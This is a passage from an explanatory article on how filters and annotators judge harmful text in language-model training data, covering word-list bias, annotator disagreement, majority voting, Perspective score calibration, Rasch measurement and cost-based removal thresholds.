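These rates are far higher than the few per cent in the earlier study because, according to the paper, they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, rather than ordinary web text. If so, the four filters' rates for cisgender people should add up to at least 100%. They add up to only 77%, including HateBERT's 0.1%, so the exact basis of the comparison is unclear.

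If the description is roughly right, the table shows which filter caught the sentences about a group, but gives little information about how often filters catch sentences about that group. The 76.8% figure therefore wouldn't mean that the Shutterstock list removes three-quarters of everything written about transgender people. The figures do suggest that sexual vocabulary triggers removal more often in text about transgender people and women than in text about other people.

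Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences about Central Americans, the most extreme rate in the audit, compared with 26.2% for other regions. The paper interprets this as bias against Central Americans but gives no example sentences and doesn't explain the cause.

The Shutterstock list caught 99.3% of the sentences, while Hatebase caught 0.2% and HateBERT 0.4%. One would expect these rates if most of the sentences came from pornography or sexual advertising that uses nationality as a label. The United Nations includes Mexico in the region, so "Mexican" may be one of the labels. The pattern is weaker for sentences about East Asians, of which the Shutterstock list caught 82.2% and Hatebase 3.0%.

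Much of the sample could also have come from a few websites that repeat the same phrases. If so, the 99.3% reflects how pornography describes Central Americans, and a news story about Guatemala would be at no special risk. Reading a few dozen of the sentences would probably show whether this happened.

### How one filter makes both mistakes

A word list can miss hostility towards a group and also delete the group's own writing. People who want to insult the group without being caught tend to avoid the obvious terms, but its members have no reason to. They may use a reclaimed slur among friends, quote an insult to describe what happened to them, or write about sexuality because it is the subject of their page.

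An invented data set has 1,000 pages about the village in the earlier example, whose people supposedly steal umbrellas. The villagers wrote 300 of the pages in their dialect, and the filter removes 42% of these, the same rate at which C4's blocklist removed pages in African American English. Outsiders wrote the other 700, including 100 hostile pages, of which 10 use open insults and 90 rely on insinuation. The filter removes all 10 pages with open insults and 6% of the outsiders' other pages.

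| | Before | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| By villagers | 300 | 126 | 174 |
| By outsiders, not hostile | 600 | 36 | 564 |
| By outsiders, openly hostile | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| By outsiders, hostile by insinuation | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| Total | 1,000 | 177 | 823 |

The filter has removed every open insult, so searching for insults would reveal no problem. But hostile pages now make up 10.3% of the total, up from 10%, and the number of pages by villagers for every hostile page has fallen from three to about two. For a model trained on the remaining pages, a larger share of the text about the village would come from people who dislike it.

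The filter would have reduced the share of hostile pages considerably if most of them had used open insults. The example also assumes that the villagers' dialect includes words on the list, which won't be true of every group or every filter. In the June 2026 audit, for example, Hatebase and Dolma's classifier flagged transgender people slightly less often than cisgender people.

Each mistake needs its own remedy. Taking identity terms and reclaimed words off a list, as Ngo and colleagues did in part, would keep many of the villagers' pages but wouldn't catch any more insinuations. A better detector might catch more insinuations and still remove a villager's account of being insulted. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a word list also publish how often it flags different groups, and that developers consult those groups about how a corpus represents them. Publishing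 the rates would at least reveal the 126 lost pages, which nobody can see by looking only at the finished corpus.

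## Annotation studies: why people disagree about what counts as dirty data

To count a filter's mistakes, someone has to decide which texts are harmful. Usually a small group of annotators reads and labels the texts, and they often disagree. The two students who would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged agreed with each other only moderately. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, but people also mean different things by "dirty", use different tests of harm, and know different things about the groups involved.

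### Four meanings of "dirty data"

In ordinary data work, dirty data is wrong or garbled. In discussions of training text, the phrase can also mean obscene text, text that harms a group of people, or text that would make a model behave badly. A document can be dirty in one sense but not in another. Suppose a court tried someone for shouting abuse at people from the village in the umbrella example, and an archive put a poor scan of the transcript online.

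| Meaning of "dirty" | Is the transcript dirty? |
|---|---|
| Erroneous or noisy | Yes, the scanning software misread many words |
| Obscene | Yes, witnesses repeat the abuse in full |
| Harmful to a group | Probably not, since it records abuse that the court was trying |
| Bad for a model's behaviour | Unknown: a model might learn the insults, or learn that people condemn them |

A well-edited essay hinting that the villagers are thieves would get the opposite answers in the first three rows. The fourth answer would still be unknown, because only a training experiment can determine it.

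Developers often remove text that harms a group, hoping to make the model behave better. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) trace discrimination and toxic output largely to training text that contains harmful language and overrepresents some social identities. But they also describe harms that build up over many pages that are each harmless, as when a model learns that a family always consists of a father, a mother and a child, and warn that measures against toxic speech can make a model work less well for some groups.

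### Four tests of harm

People who agree that they are looking for harm to a group still need a way to recognise it. They might ask what the speaker intended, what effect the text is likely to have, how the people it targets perceive it, or whether it breaks a written policy.

These tests can give different results for the same text. One example is Hawley's complaint, which Mendelsohn and colleagues quote, that "the cosmopolitan elite look down on the common affections" that once united the country. Another is a news report that quotes the complaint and explains how antisemites use the word "cosmopolitan". A third is a post in which a gay man greets his friends with a slur that other people use against gay men.

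The written policy in the table comes from the instructions to annotators in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026). The instructions define hateful text as expressing a motivation to degrade, harass or intimidate people because of political differences or discriminatory views. They treat slurs as a frequent sign of hate, but do not count text as hateful merely because it accuses someone of being hateful.

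| Test | Hawley's sentence | News report quoting it | Reclaimed slur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's intent | Unknown | Harmless, the reporter wants to inform | Harmless, the speaker is being affectionate |
| Likely effect | May encourage antisemites, while others notice nothing | Warns readers but also spreads the code | Friends enjoy it, strangers may be hurt |
| Target's perception | Depends on which Jewish readers one asks | Many may welcome it | Depends on which gay readers one asks |
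| Written policy | Unclear, and depends on whether the annotator knows the code | Not hateful | Suspect, because it contains a slur |

Intent is a poor test for crawled text, whose author and setting are often unknown. A written policy is easier to apply consistently, but this one still depends on intent because annotators must consider the writer's motivation. It also depends on what annotators know. The five annotators who applied it were Danish political science students, all highly proficient in English, but that proficiency doesn't guarantee that they would recognise American coded language.

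### How annotators' beliefs change their labels

The best-known study of annotators' beliefs is *Annotators with Attitudes*, by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021). They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people but contained no slurs, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing but no prejudice. One of the prejudiced posts read, "Where is white history month?" Participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

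The table shows how strongly some of these answers correlated with participants' racism ratings for the prejudiced posts. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

| Annotator's characteristic | Correlation with racism rating |
|---|---|
| Believes hate speech is harmful | 0.53 |
| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Conservative rather than liberal | −0.44 |
| Believes offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 |
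| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |

Squaring the last figure gives 0.33, so differences in racist beliefs statistically account for about a third of the variation in these ratings. Part of that is almost guaranteed by what the scale measures, which is denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. People who hold those views will naturally see less wrong with posts that express them.

Ratings differed less by participants' race than by their beliefs. On average, Black participants rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59. The two groups' racism ratings did not differ significantly.

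The first study used only fifteen posts, so Sap and colleagues ran a second in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. People with more racist beliefs again saw less racism in the prejudiced posts. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and the gap in racism ratings was especially large when a post contained a reclaimed slur. A classifier trained mostly on labels from such annotators would tend to keep prejudiced posts and remove posts in African American English, mistakes that a word list can also make.

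Sap and colleagues found a hint of this in Perspective. Its scores for the prejudiced posts correlated more closely with the racism ratings given by people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those given by other people (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they call the comparison a pilot.

Conservatives don't always label less text as hateful than other people do. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, Republicans used the hate-speech label more often than other groups. The association with ideology was fairly weak, but its direction suggests that the political gap in labeling depends on the material, and perhaps on whom a post attacks.

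Race may also matter more than the 2021 ratings imply. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined which groups of annotators were behind polarised labels in several toxicity and hate speech datasets. It found a consistent link between polarisation and annotators' ethnicity in all but one dataset, which came from Sap's research.

None of this shows who recognises an established dog whistle. The online workers in Kruk and colleagues' detection test included 24 liberals and 22 conservatives, too few to tell whether politics affected the results. Only two of the workers were Black.

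### When experience comes to mind

An annotator may know something relevant but not think of it while working through a list of posts. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested this in *Activating the Annotator* with 30 invented posts about immigration, religion and gender. Each post could pass for a policy concern or a cultural comment and contained no slur or call for harm, but borrowed its framing from hostile communities. The posts are therefore closer to coded harm than most test material.

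In the study, 104 annotators each rated ten posts from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). Sixty of them first had a short conversation with a language model about their own experience of the topic. The model turned each conversation into a first-person summary that the annotator could consult while rating.

| | No conversation | Conversation first |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating | 2.78 | 3.12 |
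| Rated "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Rated "not harmful" | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| Spread of ratings (entropy) | 1.88 bits | 2.05 bits |

Entropy measures how widely the ratings for a post are spread. If *p* is the share of annotators who chose a particular rating, then:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum covers all five ratings. The result is 0 if everyone agrees and 2.32 if the annotators divide evenly among them, so the ratings were already spread almost as widely as possible before the conversation widened the spread.

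Annotators' reasons also changed. In a sample of 240 written explanations, the share that relied only on a post's literal wording fell from 41% to 13%. More people cited their own experience, membership of a group, or a pattern of speech they recognised. Recruiting people for relevant experience did not by itself significantly change the harm ratings. For the posts about gender, the conversation barely changed the average rating because it moved annotators in opposite directions.

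Higher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, and Munir and colleagues acknowledge that people may have rated posts more harshly because they sensed that the study expected it. Immigration also made up 60% of the ratings after a conversation, compared with 45% of the others. The difference in topics can't fully explain the higher ratings, since 25 of the 30 posts individually received a higher average rating after a conversation. Munir and colleagues call the study preliminary. They chose posts they expected people to disagree on, so the effect on ordinary text would probably be smaller.

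### Asking the people a slur targets

One remedy is to let members of the targeted group decide. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tried this with slurs that some Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed. They recruited 21 annotators from these communities and chose 100 texts for each of three slurs. Annotators judged, among other things, whether each use was derogatory, whom it targeted, and whether they would report it as hate speech.

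The annotators agreed very little. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, they scored 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. Telling annotators to assume that the writer belonged to the group hardly helped. Agreement on whether to report a text was 0.18 under that assumption and 0.15 when they assumed the writer was an outsider.

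The annotators came from professional networks in AI and received no training for the task, so confusion about the questions may account for some of the disagreement. They also saw short texts with little information about who was speaking to whom. Interviews with seven of them suggested that personal history mattered too.

Perspective's scores generally matched the annotators' judgements better when the annotators assumed the writer was an outsider, except for the slur against women. A filter with the same tendency would treat much of a group's own speech as if an outsider had written it.

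In-group annotators can still be useful, because someone who has been the target of a code may recognise it when other people don't. But a developer who hires one person from each community gets only one opinion per community, and another member could easily give a different one.

### What a majority vote leaves out

Dataset builders commonly settle disagreements by majority vote. This works well if everyone sees the same evidence and a few people make random errors, but with a dog whistle, the people who miss the second meaning can outvote those who recognise it.

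Suppose that one person in five recognises a code. With three annotators, and with *q* as the share who recognise it, the probability that a majority flags the text is:

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 3 × 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.008 = 0.104

Hiring more annotators of the same kind makes the majority less likely to flag the coded text. Flagging any text that gets one vote would catch coded text more often, but would also remove more harmless text. In the last column, each annotator is assumed to wrongly flag 5% of harmless texts, independently of the others.

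| Annotators | Majority flags the code | At least one flags the code | At least one flags a harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 49% | 14% |
| 5 | 6% | 67% | 23% |
| 11 | 1% | 91% | 43% |

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) shows how often this problem could arise with real votes. It analysed HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each of about 20,000 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed about 950 of the 1,892 posts in the test portion. In 405 of those, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

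Muhumuza and colleagues regard this border as the main problem. They found that annotators who chose different labels often highlighted largely the same words as their reason, which suggests that the annotators drew the line in different places rather than misread the post.

However, the other 545 disputed posts, which make up 29% of the test posts, matter more for a filter that removes both hateful and offensive text. At least one annotator considered each of these posts normal and at least one did not. On the remaining 71%, all three annotators agreed about whether the post was objectionable at all.

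A model trained on majority labels correctly classified 80% of the posts on which annotators agreed and 58% of the disputed ones. Training it on the proportion of votes for each label instead made almost no difference, and modelling each annotator separately lowered the figure for disputed posts to 55%. But "correctly" here appears to mean matching the majority label, so a model whose labels matched those of a well-informed minority would have scored badly.

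The model trained on majority labels was also overconfident. When it misclassified posts on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71%. A developer looking only at its scores would have little warning that people disagreed about those posts.

HateXplain doesn't record annotators' backgrounds, so Muhumuza and colleagues could not test whether the outvoted annotators belonged to the targeted groups. They cite Fleisig and others, who argue that the majority can be systematically wrong when the target group is a minority of the annotators, and that modelling the group's own ratings recovers some of the information lost in a majority vote. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting more annotators from those groups, but say the work should be voluntary and properly paid, with mental-health support, because it exposes people to abuse aimed at themselves.

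### What a written definition changes

Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight open models on 11,315 Twitter posts. Human annotators had labelled 17% of the posts antisemitic using the definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. A model's score therefore measures how well it reproduces those annotators' use of the definition, even if the definition is precise and the model applies it the same way every time.

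Patel and colleagues first asked each model whether a post was antisemitic without defining the word, then added the definition and finally its official examples. For most models, the definition alone made little difference or slightly lowered scores. Adding the examples improved most models' scores but lowered those of Llama 8B and Mistral 24B.

Instructions about how to read a post worked better. The best model's F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.66 with a prompt that told models to look for sarcasm, coded language and quotation, and to consider whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. Most models may have done slightly better without the step that told them to check the post against the definition, although the definition itself stayed in the prompt.

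The models still made some crude mistakes. They flagged posts in which a typo had turned "likes" into an antisemitic slur, and posts about the baseball player Kiké Hernández. In a sample of 260 posts that all eight models got wrong, a quarter were quotations or news reports. The comparison slightly favored the human annotators, who could also look at images, links and replies.

Even with a fixed definition, the result depends heavily on the model and on how the question is asked. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave seven models the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions of offensive language and hate speech, varying only practical details such as whether a model saw one tweet at a time or six, and whether it had to state its confidence.

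Across all combinations of model and task design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, labelled tweets inconsistently even when nothing changed, but the other models' results also differed from one another. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%.

A model's labels can change with the design of the test, and repeating the same test would not have revealed this. When Reiter and colleagues reran a model with the same design, the median kappa between its labels was 0.91. Changing the design lowered it to 0.76, and agreement with the majority of human annotators was only 0.54. People's answers also change with the design, but by about half as much.

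The audit of Dolma used three definitions of extremism and several models, which produced different counts of extremist documents. Reiter and colleagues' results suggest that even if a developer published the exact definition behind a filter, outsiders would also need the model and the full prompt to predict what the filter removed.

### Dirt and social order

Some scholars connect these disagreements to the idea of dirt itself. The anthropologist Mary Douglas defined dirt as "matter out of place". On this view, soil is fine in a garden but dirty on a dinner table, because people have rules about what belongs there. Discard Studies' *No insides on the outsides* (2019) applies the idea to content moderators and quotes Douglas's line "Where there is dirt, there is system".

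In *It ain't all good*, Khan (2021) applies Douglas to the filtering of online speech and agrees with her that there is no such thing as absolute dirt. Khan, who publishes as Zeerak Talat, wrote parts of the argument with the media scholar Nanna Bonde Thylstrup. They argue that when a platform removes posts that don't belong, it also establishes what kind of place it is and whose manners count as normal there.

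Early on, users found that Perspective gave "I am a man" a toxicity score of 0.20 and "I am a gay black woman" 0.87. It scored "some races are inferior to others" at 0.18, but a sentence denying that Black and white people are inferior to one another got 0.73. Khan's explanation is that words for minorities probably appeared often in the toxic comments used for training, while politely worded racism was rare there.

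Khan compares Perspective with Opt Out, a browser extension that detects misogynistic posts and lets each user choose what happens to them, although its developers still define misogyny. People who use a language model have no such choice, because they all get a model trained on data that went through the same filter.

One objection to Douglas's definition is that not all matter out of place is dirt. Discard Studies' *Waste is not "matter out of place"* (2019) quotes her biographer, Richard Fardon, making this point. A lost umbrella, for example, is out of place but not dirty. Similarly, a text can be unusual or unwelcome without harming anyone. And a call to kill the people of a village threatens them even on a website where such calls are normal.

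Khan's own examples also rely on some standard of harm. The Perspective scores are objectionable because the sentence about inferior races is worse than the one about being a gay Black woman. One can say that dirt depends on a social order without thinking that all orders are equally good, and Khan clearly doesn't think they are.

Many cases are also clear even when the border is disputed. The HateXplain annotators agreed on whether to object to 71% of the posts, though they often disagreed about what to call them. This is less true of coded harm, which is deliberately borderline. Agreement on Munir and colleagues' deniable posts was close to chance.

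Douglas's idea also helps explain why a filter can satisfy its users without doing much good. *What is dirt*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, observes that people often choose dark fabrics because they hide stains, although white would be more hygienic. A word list can similarly make a corpus look clean by removing only the insults that anyone would notice.

### Political disputes over what to clean

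Calling text "toxic" or "garbage" can make a political choice sound like routine maintenance. Gibson, in *Health and toxicity in content moderation*, finds that the language of health and toxicity often leaves the hardest problems of democratic governance unaddressed. Two disputes show what this language can hide.

One dispute concerns the IHRA definition of antisemitism, which the US State Department and many universities have adopted. Supporters can point out that a shared standard is more predictable than one invented for each study. Critics mainly object that one of its examples restricts political speech. That example treats the claim that "the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavor" as a denial of Jewish self-determination, and therefore as antisemitic. Defenders can reply that, according to the definition's notes, criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country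 is not antisemitic.

A filter based on the definition could not be neutral, because it would have to either keep or remove pages that make the disputed claim. Even people who use the definition can find it hard to apply. Patel and colleagues describe a post reporting that a French broadcaster had fired a Palestinian journalist for supporting her people's cause and exposing Israel's crimes. The human annotators labelled it antisemitic, but none of the eight models did. The annotators may have seen something in the linked material that justified the label, but many people who read only the post would not call it antisemitic.

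The other dispute is about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this false and accused Grok of parroting the "legacy media". A few days later he announced on X that xAI would use a new version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data. He also asked users to suggest "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true.

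The AI researcher Gary Marcus compared the plan to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and accused Musk of rewriting history to suit his beliefs. Musk announced the plan just after Grok gave an answer he disliked, which supports the accusation.

The plan also has a reasonable defence. Web text contains many errors, and other developers also shape their models' view of the world when they choose sources and filters. The audit of C4 found that the balance of positive and negative words about Jews and Arabs differed between the New York Times and Al Jazeera. A developer who thinks a corpus leans too far one way has some reason to want to correct it.

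Musk presented the plan as removing errors. Hardly anyone opposes that, but people disagreed about which political claims are errors. The same disagreement arises when a developer removes coded prejudice that some readers consider ordinary opinion. If the developer publishes its rules, critics can at least check them. Dodge and colleagues could rebuild C4 without its blocklist and measure what it had removed, but to check a rewritten corpus, they would also need the original of every passage the model had changed.

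## Measurement studies: scoring harm on a scale and choosing a threshold

A developer who publishes a filter's definition of harm also needs to publish the filter's threshold. The right threshold depends on what the score measures, and most scores mix several things.

### Four quantities behind one score

A score could measure the probability that a text is harmful, its severity (how much harm it does if it is harmful), its explicitness (how openly the words show the harm), or how much readers agree. In the table, the sentence about 1904 is an invented code. A few people know 1904 as the year of a massacre in the village, and everyone else sees only a date.

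| Text | Probability of harm | Severity | Explicitness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "People from that village are idiots." | High | Low | High | High |
| The sentence about missing umbrellas | Fairly high | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| "That village needs another 1904", on a forum that uses the code | High | Extreme | Low | High, but most readers wrongly think it harmless |
| "holy shit, you are perfect!" | Very low | None | None, despite the swear word | High |

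A filter that reacts mainly to explicit wording would remove the insult and keep the call for a massacre. It might also remove the compliment. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that Perspective scored this real comment 0.83, although every human rater found it not at all toxic.

### What a Perspective score estimates

*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains that Perspective's developers labelled each training comment based on the share of raters who had called it toxic. A score of 0.7 should therefore mean that about 7 in 10 people would call the text toxic, which is how *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interprets it. The score doesn't measure how severe the text is, so a mild insult that 95% of readers find rude should score higher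 than a veiled death threat that 60% recognise.

The score doesn't measure agreement either. If a share *q* of readers call a text toxic, the probability that two randomly chosen readers give the same answer is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². That is 82% whether *q* is 0.9 or 0.1. Readers disagree most when *q* is 0.5.

Jigsaw offers severe toxicity as a separate attribute, according to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) notes that several studies have used a severe-toxicity score of 0.8 to pick out especially toxic texts. But this score is also a likelihood, so 0.8 indicates how likely a reader is to see severe toxicity in the text, not how severe the text is.

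The 2021 study that included the compliment compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings of severity. It counted a comment as toxic if the median rating was at least "moderately toxic". The share of toxic comments rose with the score, but even among comments scored between 0.9 and 1, no more than half were toxic. This is partly because many people see only mild toxicity. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, participants rated 39% of the data "slightly" or "moderately" toxic and only 8% "very" or "extremely" toxic.

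Researchers also disagree about whether the score is a reliable probability. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which tested how easily models produce toxic text, treated it as one because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores to match observed frequencies. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real corpus. Both can be right, because a score calibrated on one collection can be badly wrong on another.

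The size of the error is easy to estimate. If *s* is the probability in a half-toxic dataset and *b* is the share of toxic text in the real corpus, then:

odds of toxicity = *s* / (1 − *s*) × *b* / (1 − *b*)

If a text scores 0.9 and 1 in 100 texts in the corpus is toxic, the odds that the text is toxic are 9 × 1/99, or about 0.09, so the probability is roughly 8% rather than 90%. This assumes that the toxic texts in both collections are of the same kind, and that the harmless texts are too.

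The same threshold can also catch different texts after the scoring model is retrained. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts after Jigsaw had retrained its model. About 10,000 texts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. Many of the texts that moved to non-toxic contained words such as "black", "white" or "sex", so the new scores may well have been fairer. A threshold also doesn't carry over between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

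Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day and offers no help with moving to another service. After that, nobody will be able to rerun a filter that depended on it. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can at least compare new classifiers with it.

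### Ranking texts by comparison

People use rating scales inconsistently. One person may rate a comment 4 out of 5 when another rates it 2, and someone who has just read several vicious comments may rate the next one too leniently. Best-worst scaling avoids some of this inconsistency by asking people only to compare texts.

Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021), in *Ruddit*, used the method on 6,000 Reddit comments. Annotators saw four comments at a time and chose the most and the least offensive. If they chose A as the most offensive and D as the least, that settled five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. Each comment appeared in eight different sets of four, and six people judged each set, giving 48 judgements per comment. The score is:

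score = share of times chosen as most offensive − share of times chosen as least offensive

A comment that was judged 48 times, and chosen as most offensive 30 times and least offensive 6 times, would score 30/48 − 6/48 = 0.5. The scale runs from −1 for the most supportive comments to 1 for the most offensive. To check its reliability, Hada and colleagues repeatedly split the judgements into random halves and calculated the scores from each half. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88.

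Implied insults tended to fall in the middle of the scale, such as "You look like a lesbian mechanic who has a shell collection", which contains no swear word. Models also made their largest errors there. HateBERT's predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.89 overall and 0.78 for comments scored between −0.5 and 0.5, though some of that drop comes from the narrower range. HateBERT did better than the other models on moderately offensive comments, perhaps because its training text came from banned Reddit communities.

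A Ruddit score is relative to the other comments in the collection. Reddit's moderators had already removed the worst material, so a comment near 1 is bad compared with what remained. The method also can't detect a code that annotators don't know. If none of them had heard of the 1904 massacre, they would judge the sentence harmless all 48 times, and the scores from the two halves would match almost perfectly.

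### Rasch measurement

Rasch measurement comes from educational testing, where examiners need to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions and the strictness of the marker. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) applied it to 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

They started with a theoretical scale that runs from supportive speech (−2) through replies to hate speech (−1), neutral text (0), bias (1), hostility (2), dehumanisation (3) and violence (4) to support for genocide (5). Their example of bias is "They are arabs. Do you need any other explanations?", which implies an accusation without stating it. The levels mostly describe what a text supports rather than how openly it does so, so in principle a coded call for genocide belongs at 5.

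The 11,143 annotators did not place comments on this scale directly. They answered ten questions about each one, including whether it was disrespectful, insulting or dehumanising and whether it called for violence. A statistical model then combined the answers:

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the probability that a rater chooses answer *k* (for example, "strongly agree") and *p*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next answer down ("agree"). The other terms are:

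- θ, how hateful the comment is
- δ, how hateful a comment must be before people say yes to this question
- α, how hateful a comment must be before this rater says yes
- τₖ, how hard it is to move up to answer *k* from the one below

Rasch researchers call α severity, which is confusing here because a "severe" rater flags less.

For a question with only yes and no answers, we can set τ to zero. Suppose a comment has θ = 1. The question about insults has δ = −1 and the question about violence has δ = 3. Ana has α = −1, so she says yes readily, while Ben has α = 1. When Ana answers the insult question, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the probability that she says yes is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%.

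| Probability of a yes | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Is it insulting? | 95% | 73% |
| Does it call for violence? | 27% | 5% |

Ana and Ben will often give different answers, but the comment has the same θ for both. The model estimates every θ, δ and α together from all the answers, which works only if the sets of comments people rate overlap. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each person 20 comments plus 6 from a shared reference set. They report a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness.

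Disagreement between raters is much less of a problem here than in a majority vote, since the model accounts for Ana flagging more than Ben. But α is a single number for each rater. Someone who misses the 1904 code does so because they lack one fact, not because they are generally reluctant to flag hate, and adjusting for α can't supply that fact.

The resulting scores also show that Jigsaw's Perspective is a poor measure of severity. Its toxicity score had a correlation of 0.66 with the hate speech scale, and its identity attack score had a correlation of only 0.42. Kennedy and colleagues' best model reached 0.84, though it had the advantage of training on the same kind of data.

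### Language models on the same scale

Because developers now use language models to label text, *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) gave the same ten questions to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study kept the human scores for comments and questions fixed and estimated α for each model.

All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human rater, so a developer who replaced human raters with one of them and kept the same threshold would tend to remove more text. In a larger group of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52).

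The models were stricter on some questions but not others. They applied the general label "hate speech" more freely than their other answers would predict, but they were mostly more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or supported violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol concluded from the largest disagreements that models took the questions about extreme harm more literally. That is worrying for coded text such as the 1904 sentence, which calls for violence only if the reader doesn't take it literally.

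Reversing the order of the questions made four of the weaker models significantly less likely to choose a more hateful answer. For GPT-OSS 120B, it nearly halved the odds of choosing an answer one step more hateful. It had no significant effect on the stronger models.

Compared with human raters, all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general strictness would predict, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. This could be bias in the models, but the comparison can't rule out that the human raters were too lenient about comments on Muslims.

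Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' answers alone, and it ranked comments in much the same order as the human scale (a correlation of 0.92). The questions were spaced differently on the two scales, especially at the extreme end. A language model may therefore be good enough to rank texts by hatefulness, but a threshold chosen on the human scale won't mark the same level of hatefulness on the model's.

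### When to remove a text

Even a perfect scale would not determine the threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a text is harmful, *K* the loss from keeping a harmful text and *R* the loss from removing a harmless one. Correct decisions have zero loss.

- Keeping the text has an expected cost of *p* × *K*.
- Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *R*.

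Removal is better when *pK* > (1 − *p*)*R*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*K* + *R*) > *R*, so the rule is to remove the text when:

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *K*)

A company building a reading tutor for children might think that keeping a harmful page is nine times as bad as losing a harmless one. It would then remove any page whose probability of being harmful is above 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. A team building a model for historians might think that losing a harmless page is four times as bad as keeping a harmful one, which gives a threshold of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The company would remove a page with a 30% chance of being harmful and the historians' team would keep it, and both would be right given how they weigh the two errors.

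Nobody has measured *K* or *R* for a real corpus, and people put different values on them. Stranisci and colleagues' two annotators marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities. They wanted to keep 22 others, some of them very similar advertisements, because those sentences made sex workers visible. More accurate estimates of *p* would not have settled those cases.

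The cost of keeping harmful text should also rise with severity. The values below are only an illustration.

| Severity | Cost of keeping (*K*) | Remove when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mild insult | *R* | 0.50 |
| Claim that a group is inferior | 4*R* | 0.20 |
| Call for violence | 19*R* | 0.05 |

The severity is often uncertain too, so the developer multiplies the probability of each level by its loss and adds the results. Suppose two pages each have a 30% chance of being harmful, and *R* is 1. Removing either page then has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. If the first page could only be a mild insult, keeping it has an expected loss of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the developer keeps it. If the second has a 20% chance of being a mild insult and a 10% chance of being a call for violence, keeping it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 19 = 2.1, so the developer removes it.

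This gives a reason to remove some coded text even when the code is uncertain, but it is easy to abuse. Someone who claims that keeping a certain kind of text does 999 times as much harm as removing harmless text can justify removing anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being that kind. Severity levels need evidence, because otherwise a developer can set them to justify removing whatever they already wanted to remove.

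### Why a lower threshold doesn't catch coded text

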